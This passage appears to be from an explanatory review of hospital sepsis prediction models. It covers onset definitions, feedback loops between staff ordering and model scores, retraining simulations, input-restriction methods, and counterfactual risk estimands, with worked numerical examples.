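It is unclear whether version 2 still uses antibiotics as an input. STAT reported that the model relies less on antibiotic orders, but they may not have been removed entirely, and antibiotics could also enter through data on medication administration. The Tufts paper says that the model uses 66 features chosen from 900 candidates but does not name them. Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers. A cut-off test can show that version 2 ranks patients fairly well before certain orders, but not how much weight it gives to an antibiotic once a nurse has administered one.

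### When the clock starts

Every lead time in these studies depends on how the onset of sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same encounters: Sepsis-3; the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance; and SEP-1, which the government uses to measure the quality of hospital care.

| Definition | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | Median lead time | AUROC |
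|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.94 |

For the same model, definitions that placed the onset later produced longer lead times and higher AUROCs. The definitions select different patients, so timing may not explain the whole pattern, but a later onset lets any model use more hours of data and more of the staff's own actions.

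Clinicians may want to treat long before any of these times. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

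At MetroHealth, the median alert from version 2 came 4.2 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. If clinicians would have treated a patient 7.0 hours before that point, such an alert would come 2.8 hours after they would have started treatment, although its reported lead time would be positive. Weissman and colleagues warn that using predicted Sepsis-3 onset to prompt treatment could therefore delay it.

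The same MetroHealth alerts, however, came a median of 3.2 hours before the first actual order. In the older Michigan data, which used other criteria for sepsis, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before onset. Staff on a busy ward may act later than they would recommend on paper, so an alert could still help. But the survey respondents read prepared summaries and had no other patients to look after, and eight cases are too few to represent sepsis in general. Clinicians may also suspect sepsis well before they order anything, so some alerts that count as early may have come after the first suspicion.

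## What happens when staff begin to wait for the model

Most of the evaluations described so far treat clinicians' ordering as fixed. Once staff can see a model's score, they may order tests differently because of it. A physician who would have ordered lactate on a hunch might wait because the model has not raised an alert. If the model relies on lactate orders to raise alerts, the alert may then never come. A high score can instead lead staff to test patients they would not otherwise have worried about.

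### What happens to accuracy when ordering changes

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and physicians order lactate for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model alerts whenever a physician orders lactate and at no other time.

The table compares this starting point with two changes. In the first, staff wait for the model and place half as many orders in both groups. In the second, the software also displays a score that rises with the pulse, and high scores lead staff to order lactate for 100 more patients, five of whom have sepsis.

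| | Usual ordering | Orders halve | 100 extra orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for patients with sepsis | 80 | 40 | 85 |
| Orders for other patients | 90 | 45 | 185 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis among patients without an order | 2.4% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

When orders halve, the model misses 60 patients with sepsis instead of 20. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert), so it falls from (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 to (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675. The positive predictive value does not change, because orders fell by the same proportion in patients with and without sepsis. A hospital that checked only whether its alerts were correct would see no problem. It might notice that alerts had fallen from 170 to 85, but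 busy staff could welcome that.

Physicians would probably cut their orders less evenly than this. If they kept testing the obvious cases but waited for the model on the doubtful ones, its positive predictive value could even rise while it missed the patients who most needed an alert.

The loss may also not show up in the hospital's own statistics. Suppose staff diagnose sepsis only in patients they have tested. Under usual ordering, the records contain 80 cases, all with alerts, so measured sensitivity is 100%. After orders halve, the records contain 40 cases, again all with alerts, and measured sensitivity is still 100%. Measured AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.98 because the undiagnosed patients count as correct negatives. The hospital might mistake the halving of recorded sepsis for a success.

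Extra orders cause a more visible problem because staff see the additional false alerts. The model learned to give patients with an order a 47% risk, but only 31% of them now have sepsis, so it overestimates their risk. Real models use many inputs, so either change should affect them less than it affects this one.

### Falling risk scores in Bern

Some of the first evidence from a model in use comes from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where the BEACON system warns staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for recording each use of a medical model, and its 2026 version applies the format to BEACON. Over 114 days, the system recalculated the risks of 212 patients every five minutes. The log contains 223,840 records of the data available to the model, its predictions and its alarms.

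The circulatory model came from the same unit. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) describes the original version, developed on records of patients admitted between 2005 and 2016. The version in BEACON was trained on a later collection of records. The paper defines circulatory failure as a lactate level above 2 mmol/L combined with either low blood pressure or treatment with drugs that support the circulation.

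Noori and colleagues looked at records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure, when a good model should predict a high risk. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. They conclude that the model partly uses a recent test as a sign that clinicians are concerned. The low score could reassure staff, even though it reflected old data rather than an improving patient.

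These two averages are an uncertain measure of the size of the effect. They come from 8,718 records of 72 patients, and the records with recent tests may come from different patients than those with old tests. Patients with old tests may have looked healthier in other ways, such as having a lower last lactate value, which would partly justify a lower score. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by taking a stored record from the log, changing only the age of the lactate result and running the model again.

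The developers, Hyland and colleagues, had expected this problem. Before deployment, they altered the test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. But they had labeled moments with no lactate or blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and excluded them from training and testing. Laboratory results go out of date at those moments, so the check left out most of the situations in which the score would fall.

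The outcome definition may still miss some cases, because it requires a high lactate value for circulatory failure. Patients who deteriorated without a lactate test would presumably be missing from the analysis, like the undiagnosed patients in the example.

### Testing after an alarm

Noori and colleagues also examined whether staff tested more after a BEACON alarm. They compared alarms that followed at least eight alarm-free hours with randomly chosen alarm-free moments in the same patient's stay, at most 72 hours away. Staff measured lactate within four hours after 74% of the alarms and 60% of the comparison moments. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the hazard ratio was 1.84 (confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). This means that at any given moment in the four hours, a patient not yet tested was about 84% more likely to be tested if the period had begun with an alarm.

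This would be expected if clinicians order a test to check an alarm, but it does not prove that the alarms caused the tests. A patient's falling blood pressure could trigger the alarm and independently lead a physician to order lactate. Choosing comparison moments from the same stay controls for differences between patients, but not for changes in one patient's condition from hour to hour.

If the alarms do cause some of the tests, BEACON is changing its own inputs. An alarm leads to a new lactate result, and the model tends to predict higher risk when the last result is recent. A low score could also discourage testing, so the last result would get older and the score would fall further.

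In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* said that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in health care, although researchers had reported them in predictive policing. The Bern logs now contain evidence for two parts of a loop: the score falls as tests age, and staff test more often after alarms. No study has shown the part that would do the most harm, in which staff order fewer tests because a score is low and the model then misses patients it would otherwise have caught. The comparison in Bern cannot settle this because it does not show how often staff would have tested low-scoring patients without BEACON.

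### Models that learn from altered records

A slower kind of feedback, which researchers have studied only in simulations, occurs when a hospital retrains a model on records that reflect how staff responded to the old model. If staff often act on correct warnings and save patients, the retrained model assigns a lower risk to the same dangerous signs, just as ordinary treatment lowers the risk a model assigns to fever with confusion.

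Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), using data on 130,000 patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. In the main simulation, they divided the records into ten periods, changed a set share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals and retrained the model after each period. They always chose a threshold that would catch 90% of deaths.

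Performance fell even when staff prevented only 5% of the predicted deaths. After one retraining, the model had an AUROC of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.27, compared with 0.82 and 0.44 if it had no effect on the records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) puts the published range of specificity loss after one retraining at 9% to 39%.

That is a surprisingly large loss from so few prevented deaths, and another part of the simulation may explain much of it. Vaid and colleagues also relabeled as deaths 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly left unflagged, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, the model would flag 90 of the patients who died, and preventing 5% of those deaths would change four or five labels. At a specificity of 0.44, the model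 would leave 396 survivors unflagged, so neglect would change about four more labels.

The two changes involve similar numbers of patients, but the extra deaths have a larger effect. Four or five extra survivors with high scores make up only 0.5% of all survivors, while four extra deaths with low scores make up about 4% of all deaths. Catching 90% of deaths then requires a lower threshold, which flags many more survivors. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also impaired the model when there was little or no neglect, but their main results include neglect.

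Two further simulations involved more than one model. In the first, staff were already using a kidney-injury model when the hospital developed a new model to predict death. When staff prevented 5% of the correctly predicted outcomes, 18 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury became survivals in the training data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When they prevented 50%, 185 of the deaths became survivals, and specificity was 0.54.

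In the second scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and the simulation treated a prediction as invalid if staff had already acted on the other model's prediction for the same patient. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, accuracy hardly changed. When they acted on 75%, the share of death predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.49 to 0.35. This result depends heavily on the assumption that acting on one prediction always makes the other invalid. Treating a kidney problem would not always change a patient's risk of death enough to invalidate the death prediction.

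*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulation study, examined self-fulfilling predictions. In its hypothetical example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. A physician who trusts the model gives palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The study simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, and updated the models repeatedly.

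The share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged started at 20% and rose with each update. The AUROC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in almost the same order, but the false deaths had distorted the threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and its assumptions are extreme. If physicians follow every prediction, a model that wrongly flags 20% of the patients who would have survived raises deaths among 1,000 patients from 100 to 280. A hospital would probably notice that increase. False alarms generally increased more slowly when the simulated physicians followed the model only some of the time.

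The two studies also tested remedies. The best one Adam and colleagues found was to exclude every flagged patient from the data for the model's next update, which worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths. Vaid and colleagues had less success. They tried leaving out patients whose care the model had influenced, or marking those patients with an extra input, but this mostly restored a precision-based measure and not specificity.

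Both simulations changed recorded outcomes but not test ordering, so they do not show what happens when staff wait for a score before ordering lactate. Waiting could also cause problems sooner, because a change in ordering affects the inputs of the model already in use, before anyone retrains it.

### What routine monitoring can miss

Changes in care have affected models in use, but the best-documented cause of such changes is the COVID-19 pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million people to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and laboratory results. The positive predictive value fell from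 18.3% to 14.3%.

The paper's figures suggest that the positive predictive value fell because the outcome became rarer, rather than because the inputs changed. The analysis flagged the highest-scoring tenth of veterans each year, so the positive predictive value equals the sensitivity times the share of veterans with the outcome, divided by 10%. The sensitivity was about 48% in both years, but the share with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which alone lowers the positive predictive value from about 18% to 14%. This also helps explain why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by retraining the model without the shifted inputs. Hospitalization is itself a record of care, so the outcome may have become rarer partly because fewer sick veterans went to the hospital.

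A stable result can be just as hard to interpret. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a year of monitoring, starting in October 2021, of a tool that predicts blood culture results. The average AUROC was 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and statistical checks detected no drift even though the hospital repeatedly changed its COVID-19 rules. This is good evidence that the tool still worked for patients who had cultures. But the monitoring cannot show whether staff had stopped taking cultures from patients who needed them, because those patients have no result to compare with the prediction.

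### Silent running, logs and withheld alerts

By running a model silently, without showing staff its scores, a hospital can record how they behave without it. The Bern team ran BEACON this way for a brief period before the alarms went live. A silent period can reveal that a score falls as laboratory results age, since this does not depend on anyone seeing the score. It can also show how often staff test patients at each level of risk, but not whether they will wait for the model once they see its scores.

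The hospital can use its logs to repeat the measurement after launch. If staff tested 30% of low-scoring patients within eight hours before launch and only 15% afterward, they may have begun to rely on the score. A change in the patients or in hospital policy could cause the same drop, so it is a warning sign but doesn't prove that staff are relying on the score.

The log also needs to record which predictions staff saw and acted on. Otherwise, a hospital cannot tell a false alarm from a death that staff prevented. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions.

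Logs can show that a model gives the wrong weight to something staff did. In a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai, Noori and colleagues found that predicted risk was 10.2 percentage points higher for appointments staff had changed after booking, but patients missed these only 3.8 points more often than other appointments. The log does not show why. One possible cause is that local habits differ from those in the training data.

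Withholding some alarms can help separate the effect of an alarm from the effect of the patient's condition. The model still calculates these alarms, but staff do not see them. If lactate testing increased after visible alarms but not after withheld ones, the alarms would be the likely cause.

The Bern unit already withholds alarms from physicians in the first hour after admission, because physicians are at the bedside then anyway. These alarms made up 16.5% of all alarms in the logs. They are a poor comparison for later alarms, however, because staff run many tests on every new arrival.

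In a hospital in Vietnam, Noori and colleagues used a model to predict worsening tetanus in 15 patients. They sent its alerts to a separate study clinician and hid them from everyone treating the patients. The alerts therefore could not affect when the treating staff recognized that a patient was getting worse, which makes that time a fairer comparison for the model. In one patient, the study clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts for the same patient were false alarms, which makes the doubts understandable.

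To measure whether staff wait for the model, a hospital needs periods when staff know it is off. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would not work and could be dangerous. A physician cannot tell a withheld alert from a low score, so one who has learned to wait for alerts will test these patients late too, and the comparison will miss the change in habit. A hospital can instead switch alerts on and off for whole wards in different periods. Noori and colleagues collected the BEACON logs during a trial with this kind of design, but they analyzed only patients in the group with alerts. Testing rates from the periods without alerts could show whether staff order fewer tests when they have the model, although habits may take longer than one period to change back.

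Even that comparison would count only tests and would not show how much illness was missed. To find undiagnosed patients, a hospital would have to assess some people whom neither the staff nor the model had singled out. In the 1,000-patient example, fully assessing 300 patients chosen at random from those without a lactate order would find about seven with sepsis under usual ordering and about 20 after orders had halved.

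## Restricting a model to inputs that precede clinical action

A model that uses lactate orders loses that input when a physician waits for its alert before ordering lactate. Researchers have therefore tried to build models from information that exists before staff act. Some keep only age and vital signs. Others keep laboratory results but remove information about how often staff ran the tests, or only train the model to rely less on certain inputs. These restrictions reduce accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of the model's improvement over guessing.

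### Choosing inputs and a cut-off

In Yang and colleagues' approach, a developer first states which patients the model is for, how often it runs, what it predicts and how far ahead. The developer then traces each input to its origin, which may be routine monitoring, a care protocol or someone's suspicion. For the woman on the surgical ward in the earlier example, the vital signs from the 06:00 round are routine and can stay, but the lactate, culture and antibiotic orders must be removed. The nurse's note is harder to classify because it describes both the patient ("newly confused") and the nurse's response ("doctor called").

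Dropping columns is not enough if the training data still include the hours after the first order, when fluids and antibiotics may have changed the patient's pulse and temperature. The training data should stop at the recognition proxy, which is 08:15 in this case. A similar cut-off has to apply to patients who never develop sepsis. If developers shortened only the sepsis cases, most of the remaining sepsis data would come from early in the stay, and the model could use time since admission as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues also ask developers to state in advance how they will handle routine screening orders, missing timestamps and patients without a proxy.

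The developer then tests the model on the period before the proxy and repeats the test with other plausible proxies. The choice of proxy can greatly change how early the model's alarms appear to be. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER, a neural network that updates its sepsis predictions every hour. In intensive care, its alarms came a median of 12.2 hours before the antibiotic order but only 2 hours before the first lactate measurement. In about a quarter of cases, the alarm did not come before the lactate measurement.

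An earlier cut-off makes prediction harder for any model, so a fall in AUROC does not measure how much the lost inputs contributed. A cleaner experiment would train the same type of model twice on the same patients, with and without care-process features, and evaluate both versions on predictions made before the first order. Kamran and colleagues made a similar comparison, but the two models they compared had different developers and training data.

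### Data that every patient has at triage

In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) tried one of the strictest versions of this restriction. They worried about what they call an awareness deadlock, in which a physician who does not suspect sepsis orders no tests and the resulting low score reassures the physician. The model would then be worse than having no model for the patients who most need an alert.

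In one published sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, the developers replaced every missing value with −9,999. They reported that extreme values like this worked better than other ways of handling missing data. A lactate level of −9,999 is impossible, so the value only indicates that nobody measured lactate.

In Prasad and colleagues' training data, staff measured lactate in 99% of patients with sepsis and 49% of the others, and did so within an hour in 71% and 30%, respectively. Based on these percentages, ranking patients only by whether and how soon staff sent the test would give an AUROC of about 0.78.

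The researchers instead used what they call bland clinical data, which emergency department staff collect from almost everyone at triage. They kept the most useful inputs, which were age, sex and measures based on temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing, oxygen level and alertness. The model's performance was modest but fairly stable. Its AUROC was also 0.78 on the 1,164 training patients. It was 0.77 on 499 test patients from the same Boston hospital, and between 0.74 and 0.79 at four hospitals in a later period.

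Other models restricted to vital signs have done both better and worse. Prasad and colleagues cite one with an AUROC of 0.67. The review *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* reports 0.92 for InSight, which detected sepsis from six vital signs in a study of more than 684,000 patients. The choice of patients may explain much of this range. Prasad and colleagues added patients who had low blood pressure and received antibiotics, some of whom turned out not to have sepsis. Those without sepsis are much harder to tell apart from sepsis cases than patients with a sprained ankle are.

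### Laboratory results without their timing

COMPOSER keeps laboratory results, including lactate, but limits what it can learn from their timing. Its software groups measurements into one-hour intervals and takes the median of each, so two glucose tests in the same hour become one value. If an hour has no new result, the software carries the last one forward, or fills in the average if there is no earlier result.

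The network then reduces the influence of old results. It expresses each value as a distance from the average and multiplies it by this weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(α² × hours since measurement / 24))

Training sets α separately for each input. A new result has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days if α is 1. At that rate, a lactate level two standard deviations above average would count as 1.08 standard deviations above average after a day. The aim is to let the model account for the age of a result without learning that frequently tested patients are sicker.

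Testing decisions can still affect the score under this method. If nobody repeats a test that showed high lactate, the value gradually fades toward the average, so the score can fall even if the patient has not improved. Some fading is reasonable, because an old result is weaker evidence of the patient's current condition. But the effect could resemble the one in Bern, where predicted risk was much lower when the last lactate test was old. The developers there had largely missed this in their own check on regularly resampled data.

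As another safeguard, COMPOSER labels a record "indeterminate" instead of scoring it if the record differs too much from the training examples, for instance because many values are missing. In intensive care, this happened in about 25% to 28% of the hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours with it. "Indeterminate" is safer than a low score for a patient whom nobody has tested. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that the label could prompt staff to order more tests.

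These measures did not visibly reduce accuracy. In intensive care at a second hospital system, COMPOSER had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.910 for an ordinary neural network. But the two models differed in several ways, and leaving unfamiliar records unscored could by itself raise the AUROC, so the comparison does not show how hiding the timing affected accuracy.

### Penalties that favor credible inputs

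A developer can also leave every input in the model but make some of them more expensive to use. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, did this for regressions with a penalty called EYE (expert yielded estimates). Experts first mark the inputs that they recognize as risk factors. Training then minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of this penalty:

penalty = U + √(U² + K²)

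U is the sum of the absolute weights on the unmarked inputs, and K is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the marked ones. Suppose a marked and an unmarked input always have the same value, so the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and that this sum is 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the marked input, 1.21 if it is split equally, and 2 if it is all on the unmarked input. Training therefore puts all the weight on the marked input.

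Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on two tasks. The first was predicting infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals, from 4,739 inputs, 264 of which experts had marked. The second was predicting death in intensive care from 130 inputs, 16 of them marked. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | *C. difficile* infection | Death in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
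| Marked inputs only | 0.598 | 0.754 |
| All inputs, EYE penalty | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| All inputs, EYE penalty with randomly marked inputs | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| All inputs, best other penalty | 0.768 | 0.823 |

Deleting the unmarked inputs reduced performance substantially, especially for *C. difficile*, while the penalty reduced it by only 0.015 and 0.008. But the loss was small because the penalty rarely forces a model to give up useful information. It mainly affects which of several interchangeable inputs the model uses, which also explains why marking inputs at random did so little damage. If a lactate order carries information that no other input has, the model can keep using it.

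Experts may also find a care-process feature credible. Antibiotics, for example, are an established risk factor for *C. difficile* because they disturb normal gut bacteria. A penalty that favors known risk factors could therefore favor a record of treatment. To target clinicians' behavior, experts would have to mark inputs by how they arise instead of whether they make medical sense.

### Inputs chosen for stability across hospitals

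Causal reasoning is a more precise way to decide which inputs to remove. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and physicians prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. The records do not include smoking status, so a model can use aspirin as a sign of smoking. That sign becomes unreliable at a hospital where physicians prescribe aspirin differently.

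Deleting aspirin from the inputs does not solve the problem. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so what chest pain indicates about risk also depends on how many patients take aspirin. To make the model stable by deletion alone, developers would have to drop both inputs and give everyone the same risk. Similarly, if developers of a sepsis model delete the record of a fever-reducing drug, the model still receives a temperature that the drug has lowered.

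The researchers' solution, the surgery estimator, requires a diagram of what causes what, with a mark on every part that may differ between hospitals. It then removes the marked parts from the calculation. In the example, it ignores why a patient takes aspirin but keeps what aspirin does to pain:

P(cancer | pain, aspirin set) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer and that, among those who take aspirin, chest pain occurs in 50% with cancer and 5% without it. The estimated risk of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain is 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. This estimate should hold at any hospital where cancer is equally common and aspirin works the same way, whatever the local prescribing habits. However, the model no longer uses aspirin as a clue to smoking, even where it is a reliable one. The method also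 depends on a correct diagram, and unrecorded causes sometimes make the calculation impossible.

In simulations, the surgery estimator was more accurate than an ordinary regression when prescribing was very different from the training data, but less accurate when prescribing was similar. Whether a hospital should prefer the stable model therefore depends on how much practice is likely to change.

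Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, compared the two approaches for predicting sepsis. They trained an ordinary model and a stable model, based on the surgery estimator, with records from an emergency department where 11% of patients received a particular laboratory test. They then searched 10,000 other patients for the subset in which each model did worst, while keeping the mix of demographics and disease the same. The stable model did better as the subsets became more extreme, but the difference was statistically significant only for subsets of 10% of patients or fewer.

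The ordinary model did somewhat worse at a second hospital, which tested 23% of patients, but the researchers judged that even doubling the testing rate lowered its performance only slightly. However, they measured accuracy, which can hide missed cases because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, missing 50 more of about 210 cases would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

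The second hospital also tested more patients, whereas staff who wait for a model would test fewer. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) includes an artificial example in which clinicians test about 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The model uses the test result when there is one and otherwise relies on the absence of a test. Its performance suffered more when testing fell than when it rose, and a small rise improved it slightly.

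### What TREWS and COMPOSER use

Two sepsis systems in clinical use show how far developers have restricted inputs in this way. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS from a 2015 score for septic shock. According to the review *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, that score's inputs included heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count and measures based on expert opinion.

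The later system, TREWS, openly uses clinicians' behavior. Its developers write in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that it "learns from provider behavior over time" to improve successive predictions. At the hospital they describe, they responded to staff feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert.

The FDA (2026) cleared the commercial version, made by Bayesian Health, on April 30, 2026. Its intended-use description, reproduced by Innolitics (2026), lists patient information, other illnesses, the main complaint on arrival, laboratory results and vital signs, but also procedures, medications and consult orders. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that company officials nevertheless call it the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion. Both statements can be true,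 because a model may use orders when they exist and still raise some alerts without them. Testing the device's scores from before the first relevant order could show whether it detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, which the list of inputs cannot show.

COMPOSER's original version was much more restricted. Its 40 inputs were 8 vital signs, 26 laboratory measurements and 6 background variables, with no antibiotics or cultures. But the laboratory measurements included lactate and troponin, which staff often order because they suspect a problem. The background variables included the type of intensive care unit and the length of stay, which also reflect decisions about care.

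Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the version that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022 also used other illnesses and current medications as inputs. They do not specify which medications, so it is unclear whether an antibiotic that a physician has just ordered could raise the score.

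Treatments remain common inputs in other models. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients*, a systematic review from December 2025, lists antibiotics, fluids, mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure among the core types of input.

### Traces that remain and observations that disappear

Even when a model is limited to vital signs, its predictions can reflect a nurse's worry, because worried nurses measure more often. Converting the data to hourly values does not fully hide how often they measure. If a nurse takes a patient's pulse every hour, the record might read 96, 101, 99, 104. If the nurse takes it once in four hours and the software carries the value forward, the record reads 96, 96, 96, 96. A model that uses trends can distinguish these patients by how often the number changes. Using only measurements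 from scheduled rounds would remove this signal, but it would also delay any alert until the next round.

Laboratory results have a similar problem, since a lactate value exists only because someone ordered the test. A developer could keep only the tests that a ward runs on nearly everyone, such as a routine morning blood count. This works only as long as the ward keeps running those tests routinely, and it excludes the more specific tests that often matter most.

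Restricting the inputs also does not change the label. In both COMPOSER studies the label depends on cultures and antibiotics, so if physicians at the training hospital tend to overlook sepsis in older patients without a fever, the model will learn to give such patients low scores.

Restriction can also remove real information about the patient. A nurse may notice that someone is newly confused, has mottled skin or looks much worse than yesterday, and no monitor records any of this. Sometimes the only trace in the data is the test that the nurse's call prompted, so deleting that order to remove evidence of suspicion also removes the information about the patient's condition.

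Prasad and colleagues tried to recover such observations by adding three objective yes-or-no questions, to be answered after the triage interview. They also added an indicator for major chronic illness. The AUROC on the test patients rose from 0.77 to 0.83, about the same as the 0.82 of a model with 24 inputs. At the four later hospitals it was between 0.78 and 0.83. A model can therefore use some of what staff notice before anyone has ordered a test, provided that the software prompts nurses to answer the same questions for every patient.

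The gain is promising but uncertain because the researchers did not test its statistical significance. Reviewers also used the triage note and the first account of the illness to answer the questions, without knowing the outcome. Nurses in a crowded emergency department might answer less carefully or skip the questions.

The better model would also raise many false alarms. At the lower of two thresholds, it detected an average of 79% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 67% of the other patients. Its positive predictive value was 52%, but sepsis was unusually common in the study. In an ordinary group of 1,000 emergency patients, 20 of them with sepsis, it would flag about 16 of the 20 and 323 others, so its positive predictive value would be about 5%. Prasad and colleagues suggest using models based on triage data to prompt a lactate test or another check of vital signs, which is a more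 realistic role than diagnosing sepsis.

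## Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

A model that uses only age and vital signs can still mislead staff if treatment has changed the outcomes in its training data. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program in the project learned readable rules, including that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

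Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

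Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided against using them on patients. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. With logistic regression, the team could see the weight on asthma and correct it by hand.

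Caruana and colleagues later analyzed 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86% died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so an expert can inspect each curve and delete or redraw it. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Deleting the asthma term removes a dangerous prediction, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely a patient with asthma is to die without intensive care.

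The explanation rests on doctors' judgment, because the model's 46 inputs did not include treatment. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some may have been less ill on arrival, and the data cannot show how much of the low death rate came from treatment.

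### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma receive intensive care, and 5% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated patients die. The death rate for the whole group is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A model that has asthma as an input but not the treatment will predict 6.5%, well below the average of 10.86%, so the group looks low-risk. If a hospital therefore left 1,000 such patients untreated, about 200 would die instead of 65, assuming the untreated patients in the records are typical of the group.

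Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and let X stand for the model's inputs. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk under usual care. Statisticians write Y⁰ for the outcome a patient would have without the treatment and Y¹ for the outcome with it. They call these potential outcomes because each patient experiences only one of them. A physician needs the counterfactual predictions P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) and P(Y¹ = 1 | X), which are 20% and 5% in the example.

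When treatment can start after the prediction is made, there are more ways to define the risk being predicted. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four estimands, which are exact definitions of the quantity a model should estimate. They illustrate them with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. In the table, T is the time to death, V is the time to transplant, h is ten years, and T⁰ is the time to death if the patient never receives a transplant. The figures are for a 50-year-old on hemodialysis.

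| Estimand | Notation | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with or without a transplant | P(T ≤ h) | 43% |
| Death or transplant, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ h) | 95% |
| Death before any transplant | P(T ≤ h and T < V) | 34% |
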